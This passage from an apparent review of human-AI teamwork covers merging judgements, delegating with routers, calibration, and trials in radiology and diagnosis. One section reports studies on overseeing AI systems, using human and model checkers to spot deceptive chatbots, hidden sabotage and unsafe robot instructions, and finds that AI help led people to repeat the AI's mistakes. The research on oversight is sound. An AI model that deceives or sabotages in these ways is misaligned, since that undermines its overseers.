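An ideal judge would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count the AI's prediction as evidence only as far as it added to what they already knew. The radiologists' *d* was 0.88, but their *b* was only 0.26, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the proper weight. Underweighting alone could not have made their decisions worse, because it would have moved them in the right direction but not far enough. But the model fitted best when it also assumed correlation neglect, meaning that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own even though both came from the same X-ray.

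An invented case shows how this does harm. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 50%, while the AI, which has seen the same shadow, puts it at 30%. If she treats the AI's figure as independent evidence, she will become more confident, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. With the weights above, her estimate rises to 59%. If she realized that the AI had found the same shadow less suspicious than she did, she would probably lower her estimate. The real radiologists made this kind of error. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, while the model's ideal judge would have lowered them.

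When the researchers recalibrated the radiologists' probabilities, the pattern was much the same, so miscalibration does not explain the result. Correcting a person's confidence may therefore not be enough if they don't allow for the overlap between their evidence and the AI's.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the best way to divide the cases, given how these radiologists behaved. For one common condition, the best policy usually gave a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen the AI's prediction. It gave few cases to radiologists with AI assistance, partly because seeing the prediction did not save them time. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would have used assistance far more often.

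The experiment has two main limits. First, it used specialists' opinion as the standard for correct answers, although other standards gave similar results. Second, the AI was a 2019 image classifier that gave probabilities without reasons, and radiologists might respond differently to a system that could discuss the image or read the patient's history.

### Who gains from assistance

Experiments that track individuals can test more directly whether better judges know better when to trust themselves. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, found that AI assistance helped less able people more and, among people of equal ability, helped those with more accurate beliefs about their own ability more. People who knew they were bad at the task gained the most.

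Results for the radiologists are less clear. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 of them and found that neither their experience nor their accuracy without AI reliably predicted how much they gained from it. Less accurate radiologists appeared to gain more when Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. Using the same cases can mislead because a radiologist who has bad luck on them will look unskilled, and will then seem to improve with AI simply because the bad luck ends.

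Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analyzed all 227 radiologists on 15 diagnostic tasks, again using separate cases to measure skill and improvement. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, those who were one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 percentage points more with AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained about 0.5 points more.

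The second result was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured calibration with the expected calibration error instead. Even so, the study suggests that skill and self-knowledge have separate effects, so one cannot assume that a more accurate doctor will be better at using an AI. These studies measure how much people improve over working alone, and accurate people have less room to improve. The results therefore don't rule out that experts are better at spotting an AI's mistakes.

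In a small study by Song and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, 10 readers evaluated 100 chest-imaging cases with a language model's help. The researchers concluded that expertise may protect readers against persuasive but wrong reasoning.

### Doctors with language models

Two trials let us compare doctors alone, doctors with a language model, and the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US doctors to work on up to six written cases, using either the usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The doctors listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had written them.

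*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of case and grading with 70 doctors and a customized version of GPT-4. One group consulted the AI from the start. The other answered first, then gave the AI the case and their answers. The AI compared those answers with its own and commented on the differences.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
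|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median scores) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |

In the earlier trial, access to GPT-4 produced an estimated gain of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. It adds that nobody tested the proposed reasons for the small effect, such as poor prompts or doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

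The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial clearly did better with the AI than without it, which shows augmentation, but neither group beat the AI alone. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results and 90% according to its abstract. The differences between the teams and the AI were not statistically significant, but the AI's score came from only 30 answers, so the trial could have missed a real difference. The trial also cannot show which feature of the new design helped, because no group used an ordinary chatbot.

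When the doctor answered first, the AI's opinion may not have been independent. Everett and colleagues instructed it to analyze the case before considering the doctor's answers, but judging from the transcripts, those answers seem to have influenced it anyway. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore give the AI the case without their own diagnosis.

Other trials have had mixed results:

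- In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with only the usual sources.
- In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors who saw a model's standard answer to radiology cases were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant.
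- *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.
- In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists made fewer errors with Google's medical model AMIE than without it. They reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of its responses, and usually caught them. The trial did not test the model working alone.

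*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which students with a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than both students without it and the model alone. A team can therefore beat a language model even if its human member is not yet a doctor. The trial covered only one specialty, though, and its authors note that experiments have rarely shown this kind of complementarity.

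### Written cases and real patients

Written cases probably make the model look better than it would in practice. Doctors had already examined the patients, ordered tests and selected the relevant facts. A model that does well with this summary might do worse if it had to question a confused patient or decide which symptoms to ask about. The doctors in these trials also couldn't see or talk to the patient, so they lacked much of the private information they might otherwise have added. Because graders gave points for listing evidence and next steps, a thorough written answer could score well even if its final diagnosis was no better.

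*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized trials of language models for diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. The study tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while doctors questioned simulated patients. Researchers have run large randomized trials with real patients in mammography screening, but those tested image-reading systems, not chatbots.

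*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of cases where it found no clot and 84% of cases where it found one. At first they rejected 30% of its positive findings, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists overruled about half of its positive findings, while others accepted nearly all.

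The growing agreement could mean that radiologists learned when the AI was reliable or that they stopped checking it carefully, and agreement rates alone can't show which. Follow-up scans offer a partial check on cases where a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found. In 54% of these scans, taken within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but in other patients the clot may have cleared after treatment.

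## Delegating cases to the human or the AI

In most experiments on human-AI teams, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. With delegation, only one of them answers each case, so the person doesn't have to weigh the AI's advice. The person, the AI, or a router trained on past cases can choose who answers.

### People and AI as delegators

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared the first two arrangements. In an experiment run in 2018, 449 online workers each sorted 100 photos of everyday objects and animals, choosing from ten categories for each photo and earning 5 cents per right answer. One group worked alone. Another group could hand any photo to a Google image classifier, knowing its overall accuracy but not seeing its answers.

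The researchers later simulated delegation by the AI, pairing the classifier with each member of a third group, who had sorted all the photos alone. They used the person's answer when the classifier's confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and the classifier's answer otherwise.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People delegating to the AI | 74.0% |
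| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegating to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect selection | 89.9% |

Delegating cases to people raised the AI's accuracy by 10 points, out of the 12.9 that perfect selection of cases would have added. People gained 2.3 of a possible 18.2 points by delegating to the AI, and that gain could be due to chance. Only 3 of the AI's 146 partners made the pair less accurate than the AI alone.

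Among photos that at least 70% of workers got right, people sensibly delegated the harder ones more often. Among more difficult photos, Fügener and colleagues found no relationship between difficulty and how often people delegated.

A second experiment, with 453 people, tested whether people lacked a good strategy for delegating. Everyone rated their certainty on each photo from 1 to 4. Those who could delegate as they liked handed over 13% of the photos and reached 74.8% accuracy. A second group, advised to delegate whenever their certainty was below 4, handed over 34% and reached 76.7%. For a third group, the researchers automatically delegated every photo rated below 4, and accuracy was 77.5%. Neither of the last two results differed reliably from the AI's own accuracy of 77%.

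So people were willing to delegate, and Fügener and colleagues conclude that they failed because they could not tell which photos they would get wrong. That is true mainly of the hard photos. Across all the photos that the first group kept, accuracy rose steadily with certainty, from 43% at the lowest level to 87% at the highest. Shared difficulty may also have played a part. If people in the automatic group were right on 87% of the photos they kept, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of those they passed on. (That figure is rough, because some people in this group seem to have overstated their certainty to avoid losing photos.)

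Feedback did not help in a later experiment. Participants who saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after each photo delegated 12.4% of photos, compared with 12.0% for those without feedback, and were no more accurate. When the photos were blurred, the AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people were 48% accurate, but having the AI delegate to people at the best cut-off still raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points.

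These early results come from an unusually favourable case, because the classifier's average confidence, 76.9%, almost exactly matched its accuracy. Many newer systems are much worse at recognising their own errors. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), language models could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. When a model explained its choice, it sometimes seemed to adjust its estimate of its own accuracy to fit the decision, and sometimes its decision contradicted its reasoning.

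Later experiments suggest that people can learn to delegate better if they get the right information about the AI. In *Enhancing AI Use*, Taudien, Fügener and colleagues showed people the AI's certainty before each decision, told them afterwards whether the AI had been right, or did both. Either kind of information alone had no effect or made the human-AI pair less accurate. With both, people delegated more often and chose better cases to delegate. This makes sense, because people need to see outcomes to learn what a stated certainty means, but outcomes alone don't show in advance which of the AI's answers will be wrong.

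Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) tried to improve people's judgment of their own ability. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents predicted apartment prices and 200 finance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Some first saw charts of how the AI generally used each piece of information, such as whether a loan applicant was a new client. These participants judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. They benefited mainly when the AI's method differed from their own, which made them less overconfident. The AI was a numerical prediction model with a fixed method that a chart could summarize. There is no such summary for a chatbot, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

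### How to train a router

A router takes the choice away from both parties. The simplest kind needs only a cut-off for the AI's confidence, and Xu and colleagues describe how to find one:

1. Collect cases with known answers. Have the AI and people answer each case separately and state their confidence.
2. Set some of the cases aside for testing. Xu and colleagues used 634 for training and 952 for testing.
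3. Recalibrate both parties' confidence on the training cases.
4. Try every cut-off from 0% to 100% in steps of one point. The AI answers the cases at or above the cut-off, and people answer the rest. Keep the cut-off that gives the most right answers.
5. Measure the router's accuracy on the test cases.

The last step is necessary because the best of 101 cut-offs will look good on the training cases partly by luck.

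In the independent version of the running example, sending the human every case where the AI's stated confidence is 90% gives 805 right answers out of 1,000, so the search would select a cut-off that does this. In the version with shared hard cases, the same cut-off gives 450 + 280 = 730. The AI alone gets 750, so the search would send no cases to the human. The joint record from step 1 lets the router avoid the harm that two separate records can cause, but in this version the router does no better than the AI alone.

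A second cut-off, for the human's confidence, can fix this problem. If the router uses the human's answer whenever the human says "95%" and the AI's answer otherwise, the pair gets 770 of the 1,000 cases right. But the human has to answer every case first, so the router saves no work.

More ambitious routers use the content of each case. Suppose a system chooses among three diagnoses. Researchers add a fourth option, "ask the doctor", and train the system on past cases with this cost, which Nalisnick and colleagues set out in general form:

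- If the system names a diagnosis, the cost is 1 when that diagnosis is wrong and 0 when it is right.
- If the system asks the doctor, the cost is 1 when the doctor's diagnosis is wrong and 0 when it is right.

The average loss is then the pair's error rate, and it is lowest if the system asks the doctor whenever the doctor is more likely than the model to be right. Training adjusts the model in many small steps, but a small step usually changes no decisions, so the error count doesn't show which way to adjust the model. Researchers therefore minimize a smoother quantity, called a surrogate loss, designed to lead to the same decisions.

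Either kind of router needs the human's answers to the same cases the AI answered. Ordinary medical data sets, which pair scans with diagnoses, are not enough unless they also record what a doctor thought before learning the outcome. A router trained on one group of doctors learns that group's strengths, and their successors may have different ones.

### Two designs in breast screening

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns which medical cases to send to a clinician. It learns the range of AI confidence scores where clinicians do better than the AI, using the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case, without using the scan itself. New cases with scores in that range go to a clinician.

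In a calculation on past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers, and would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. No patient's care depended on the results, and the clinicians had formed their opinions under the old system, in which they read every scan.

A Swedish trial tested a different design on about 106,000 women. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and the suspicious areas the AI had marked. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The AI's score therefore determined how many radiologists read a mammogram, but radiologists always made the decision.

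*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported the full results. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%.

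This is much stronger evidence than a simulation because the trial randomly assigned real patients to groups. It shows augmentation with less human work, but it can't show complementarity because no group had its mammograms read by the AI alone. It also can't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of showing radiologists the AI's marks.

### Routing judgements about AI output

Routing could also help people supervise AI systems. Developers need to know whether a model's statements are true and its actions are safe, but both people and other models make mistakes when checking. Two studies in 2026 tested whether routers could combine the strengths of human and AI checkers.

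In a study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions, while the majority vote of the people who answered each question was right on 49.9%. The best router reached 69.3%, a gain over the AI alone of 0.4 points, or about four questions. The researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

Sending some questions to people could improve little on using the AI alone, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The AI was right and people wrong on about 28%. To beat the AI, a router would have had to send the first kind of question to people at more than three times the rate of the second. The AI's low confidence was a poor way to identify the first kind. On the questions where it was least confident, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and people only 28.4%. The routers used the AI's answer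 for 93 to 99% of questions.

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each question, and the researchers used their most common answer as the human answer. That answer was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time.

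The opportunity was 12.7% of questions and the risk 15.5%. Perfect selection would have reached 78.0% accuracy. The opportunity was this large partly because Shi and colleagues left out tasks on which a model scored 70% or more in a preliminary test. It will usually be smaller in everyday work, where an AI may be right far more often.

The study then tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, recalibration method and human-AI pairing. For each one, it compared several routing rules and kept the one that did best on the test questions, which makes routing look better than it would in practice. Even so, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI working alone. When all the test questions were pooled, the largest gain over the AI alone was 1.3 points, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Perfect selection between the human's and the AI's answers could have added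 about 13 points in that case.

Some of the trained routers hardly used people. One used both parties' confidences to predict each party's chance of being right. It chose Gemini every time, so it missed all 418 test questions on which people could have corrected Gemini. A router with a single cut-off caught 15 of them.

In one group of robot questions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted, so a supervisor would want to use the human answers. But the routers measured Sonnet's confidence by asking it each question five times and counting how often its answers agreed. On 39 unsafe instructions that people would have caught, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so its confidence was at its maximum and the router kept its answer.

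### Why better calibration did not help

Recalibration brought the AI's average confidence much closer to its accuracy but did not reliably improve the routers. Routing well requires identifying which answers are wrong, and recalibration cannot provide that information.

In the extreme case, the AI has an AUROC of 0.50, as GPT-5-mini did on the deception questions. Perfect recalibration would then give all its answers about the same confidence, so a router that compares confidence with a cut-off would have to send people all the cases or none.

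The models in the later study were only slightly better. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Shi and colleagues measured the human groups' confidence by the agreement among the three raters, which had an AUROC of 0.64. A router that compares two such weak signals will often pick the wrong party.

Shi and colleagues fitted the recalibration on questions from many tasks at once. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 4–9 points over the whole collection, but the gap within a single task was still 14–18 points.

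Recalibrating an AI's confidence on all questions together can lead to worse delegation than recalibrating it separately for each kind of question. Suppose an AI says "80%" on two equally common kinds of question and is right on 90% of one kind and 60% of the other. A person is right on 70% of both. Recalibrating on all the questions together changes every "80%" to 75%, the AI's average accuracy. Since this is above the person's 70%, the router always uses the AI and gets 75% right. If each kind were recalibrated separately, the router would send the second kind to the person and get (90% + 70%)/2 = 80% right.

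Xu and colleagues suggested probing a model's internal activity to catch confident errors. Shi and colleagues tried this with Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model from Alibaba. Among other methods, they trained a probe to predict from the question alone whether a person would do better than the model. It sent 95.8% of questions to people. No method based on internal activity consistently beat the better of the human and the model across the eight tasks, although some did on particular tasks.

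Replacing the person with a second AI would have lowered the highest accuracy that delegation could reach. Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's, and perfect selection between the two models would have reached 74.9%, compared with 78 to 79% for perfect selection between either model and people.

### Help that makes people repeat the AI's errors

When a router sends people the cases that an AI finds hard, giving them the AI's help can defeat the purpose of asking them. The router already keeps the AI's answer where the AI is likely to be right, so a person adds value only by being right where the AI is wrong.

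Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table shows how often the human groups were right on questions that the same model got wrong on its own.

| Help | Without help | With help |
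|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On questions that the model got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the first kind of help and 11.5 with the second. Their accuracy fell on questions it got wrong, a loss that the overall figures don't show because total accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with the first kind and 64.5% with the second. With Sonnet's three answers, the opportunity falls from 12.7% of questions to about 7%, and the accuracy of perfect selection from 78.0% to about 72%.

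Offering alternatives did not help as the researchers had hoped. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of the three was right, people who chose from the list found the right one only 11% of the time on one deception task and 16% on the task about users' preferences. They did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, so its reasons must have been persuasive or the error hard to see. The second kind of help often left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions.

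These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the judgements with and without help in separate studies, and their records do not show that participants were randomly assigned between them, so different kinds of people may have joined each. The models also had web search when answering some questions alone but not when helping people, so the advice people saw was not always the answer that was scored. The fall of about 15 points appeared with both kinds of help, which makes it less likely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

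Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. Splitting questions into smaller ones helped with searching for facts and reading long texts but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening with a possibly dishonest chatbot, the AI produced smaller questions about gardening but none about whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously.

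### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had more success in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), with a single task and a different kind of help. At Google DeepMind, they built an AI that checks facts with a search engine, and tested it on 1,918 sentences from chatbot responses. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, compared with 75.1% for individual online raters and 80.6% for the raters' majority vote.

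The AI's confidence was the share of up to 50 sampled verdicts that agreed. When this was 62% or less, the router used the human majority vote instead, which happened for 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. Unlike in the study of GPT-5-mini, people did better than the AI on the cases where it was unsure. They were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The researchers chose 62% because it was among the cut-offs that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly too high, but a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

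They then tried nine kinds of help on the low-confidence sentences, with about 72 people getting each kind and about 72 getting none. The only kind that reliably improved overall accuracy was showing people the search results and quotations the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict.

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
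| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right. But where the AI was wrong, people did significantly worse than without help, so the two effects roughly cancelled. Quotations from websites are useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them, and people can still draw their own.

Showing people two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", avoided the harm but brought no benefit. People may have ignored the arguments.

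With a larger group of raters who saw the quotations, the router reached 91.3%. This is one of the few results in which a team clearly beats an AI that is better than its human members. Part of the two-point gain over the 89.3% reached with unassisted raters' votes may come from practice, because the raters with quotations worked later and many had taken part before.

### When people or models change

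Practice changed the effect of the AI's assistance. In a third round, Jain and colleagues used the same pool of raters, who had by then checked many more sentences. Their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than working alone. Routing each sentence to either the AI or the unassisted raters was still more accurate than relying on either alone, at 90.3%.

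A router trained on the first round would have underestimated these people and sent them too few cases. When the AI improves, a router can make the opposite error and send people too many. In the independent version of the running example, the router sends the human the 500 cases where the AI's stated confidence is 90%. Suppose a new version of the AI still states 90% on these cases but is right on 75% of them, compared with 71% for the human. A router with the old cut-off would still send them to the human and get 20 fewer right answers than if it left them to the AI. The AI's stated confidence wouldn't reveal this loss, because it hasn't changed.

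Delegation rules based on the kind of question, rather than the AI's confidence, did not carry over to a new model and new tasks in one test. Shi and colleagues wrote the rules from patterns that Xu and colleagues had found with another model on other tasks. For example, people were better at spotting emotional manipulation, and AI was better at spotting sabotage hidden in routine technical work. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, read each new question and applied the rules. Compared with using that model's own answers throughout, this scored 4.6 points higher on one deception task, 6.9 points lower on the cultural questions and about a point lower on average over the eight tasks.

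A working router also makes these changes harder to notice, because people answer only the cases it sends them and their record on other cases stops growing. If the router underestimates how accurate people are on some kind of case, it will never collect the answers that would correct the estimate. The remedy is to send a small random share of cases to both parties, regardless of the router's choice, and check the outcomes. A hospital with 10,000 scans a year would add 500 a year to its joint record by doing this for 5% of them. That is enough to notice a large change in either party within the year, but far too few to track dozens of combinations of human and AI confidence.

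## Combining two judgements by a formula

In combination, the human and the AI judge each case separately, and a formula merges their judgements. A router, by contrast, uses only the answer of the party it chooses. Combination takes more human work than delegation because the person has to judge every case.

### Averages

The simplest formula is the average of the two probabilities. If a doctor puts the chance of a disease at 80% and an AI puts it at 40%, the result is 60%. The squared error of an average is at most the mean of the parties' squared errors, as noted earlier. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), a paper on pooling forecasts from AI models, restates the classic result that it is lower by an amount that depends on how much the parties differ. For two probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, that amount is

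((*q*₁ − *q*₂)/2)².

The doctor puts the chance of disease at 80% and the AI puts it at 40%. Because they differ by 40 points, the squared error of their average is 0.04 lower than the mean of their separate squared errors, whether or not the patient has the disease. But the better of the two may still do better alone. If the patient is ill, the doctor's squared error is 0.04 and the average's is 0.16.

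A weighted average gives more weight to the more accurate party. Suppose both parties estimate a number, with no consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. If *h* and *a* are the typical sizes of the human's and the AI's errors and *ρ* is the correlation between those errors, the best weight for the AI's estimate is

(*h*² − *ρha*)/(*h*² + *a*² − 2*ρha*).

This gives the earlier weight of 0.8 for an AI whose errors are half the size of the human's and independent of them. The weighted average then has a typical error 11% smaller than the AI's, while a simple average would have one 12% larger. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight for the AI is 1, so the human's estimate adds nothing.

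### Adding log-odds

An average always lies between the two probabilities, which makes it too cautious when they rest on separate evidence. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and either a scan or an unrelated blood test alone would raise that to 80%. Each result alone gives odds of 4 to 1, and together they multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average is still 80%.

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the rule is usually written as

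merged log-odds = human's log-odds + AI's log-odds − log-odds of the base rate.

The base rate is how common the outcome is before anyone looks at the case. The human and the AI have each already allowed for it, so the formula subtracts its log-odds once to avoid counting it twice. At a base rate of 50% the log-odds are zero and the subtraction changes nothing, but at other base rates it can matter a great deal. If 10% of patients have a disease and two independent judges each put a patient's chance at 30%, the merged probability is 62%. It is higher than either estimate because each judge, despite thinking the patient was probably healthy, had found separate evidence that tripled the usual risk.

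The rule is correct if both parties are calibrated and their judgements are independent given the true answer. When the parties share evidence, the merged probability is too extreme. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compared weighted versions of both rules on pairs of language models that forecast events. In all four groups of models, the best weighted average had a better Brier score than the best log-odds combination (in one group, 0.141 against 0.164). This may be partly because the models' errors overlapped.

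### One disagreement worked out

In the running example, suppose the human says "yes" with 70% confidence and the AI says "no" with 90% confidence. Assume that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand and that the human's and the AI's errors are independent.

The human is 70% confident in "yes" and the AI is 90% confident in "no", so their odds of "yes" are 7 to 3 and 1 to 9. Multiplying these gives 7 to 27, or a 79% probability of "no". But at these confidence levels, the human's past answers were right 65% of the time and the AI's 60%. Using those rates instead, the odds of "yes" are 65 to 35 and 40 to 60, which multiply to 26 to 21, or a 55% probability of "yes".

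| Probability of "yes" | Stated confidence | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 70% | 65% |
| AI | 10% | 40% |
| Simple average | 40% | 52.5% |
| Log-odds added | 21% | 55% |

We can check the 55% by counting. The example has 300 cases with these two confidence levels. If errors are independent, the human and the AI disagree on 141 of them, and the human is right on 78 of those, or about 55%.

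With two parties, two options and even prior odds, adding log-odds always picks the same answer as following the higher recalibrated confidence. Log-odds rise with confidence, so when one party says "yes" and the other "no", the sum favours whichever is more confident. A simple average also picks the same answer. In the running example, all three rules get 80.5% of cases right when the errors are independent. In the version with shared hard cases, they get 73% right, while the AI alone gets 75%.

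A formula can do better than the simpler rule when someone needs a probability and not only an answer. In the 159 of those 300 cases where the human and the AI agree, their answer is right 74% of the time, and the log-odds formula also gives 74%. The simpler rule gives 65% whether they agree or not. Someone who should act only above 70% would never act using the simpler rule, but would act whenever the two agreed if they used the formula.

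With more than two parties, the merged answer can differ from the most confident party's answer. Suppose two people with the same record both say "yes" with 95% confidence, and the AI says "no" with 99%. After recalibration, each person's confidence is 80% and the AI's is 90%. If all three make independent errors, the odds of "yes" are 4 × 4 to 9, a probability of 64%, so the merged answer should be "yes" even though the AI is more reliable than either person.

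When there are more than two options, the formula can also favour one that neither party ranked first. Suppose three diagnoses are equally common. A doctor gives them 50%, 45% and 5%, and an AI gives them 5%, 40% and 55%. Multiplying the two figures for each diagnosis and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives the second diagnosis 77%.

### People and image classifiers

In practice, errors are seldom independent. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents an early model that estimates this dependence from data. In the study, 145 people and five image classifiers sorted 1,200 pictures, shown at four levels of distortion, into 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven". People rated their confidence as low, medium or high, while the classifiers gave a probability for every category. From pictures with known answers, the model estimated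 how accurate each party was, how each expressed confidence, and how closely their underlying scores were correlated. It then combined their judgements on new pictures.

The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. A person therefore added more new information to a classifier than a second classifier did.

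Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a human-classifier pair could beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. Some pairs did, even though the person was less accurate than either classifier. Pairs that included AlexNet, a weak classifier, did not always beat two people. They did not test larger groups of classifiers.

The benefit survives only a limited gap in accuracy, and the size of that gap depends on how correlated the scores are. With correlations close to the measured values (0.33 for a person and a classifier, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two classifiers), the formula implies that a person who is right on 70% of the images passes the test only with a classifier that is right on roughly 54 to 91% of them. If the person's and the classifier's scores were uncorrelated, the range would be wider but still limited.

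The merged answers were much more accurate when the formula used confidence as well as the chosen categories. On the most distorted images, merging only the categories gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the classifier's probabilities instead raised it to 70.7%. Using both, and correcting for the typical mistakes of the person and the classifier, gave 74.8%.

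### Doctors and language models

A doctor can name any of thousands of diseases, rather than choosing from a fixed list as an image classifier does. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) merged such open-ended answers in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They used 2,133 written cases with 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians, and asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most probable diagnoses in order. Software matched different names for the same disease.

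The formula gives each diagnosis one point for a first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. It multiplies the points from each list by a weight for whoever wrote it, then adds them up. Suppose a physician and two models each have a weight of one and rank a different disease first, but all rank lupus second. Lupus wins with 1.5 points, because each disease ranked first gets one.

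The researchers learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Each member of a group starts with a weight of 1 and gains more for a right diagnosis when more of the others are wrong. In a group of three, a member who alone is right gains two thirds, two who are both right gain a third each, and nobody gains if all three are right.

The merged lists beat the best single party and the group of all five models. Adding one physician improved every model, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. The physicians helped because they made different mistakes from the models. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34 to 54% of cases. Individual physicians named it in 30 to 38% of those cases, and groups of five physicians named it in 55 to 65%. Two models were also more likely to give the same wrong diagnosis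 than a physician and a model were.

The best model gained least from a physician's help, and current models are much stronger than those in the study. The benefit in a clinic may also be smaller, because the editors who selected the cases may have left out common, simple ones and very hard ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they found as an upper limit.

### Predicting neuroscience results

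Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used a simpler formula that works with any number of people and models. For a question with two options, it is

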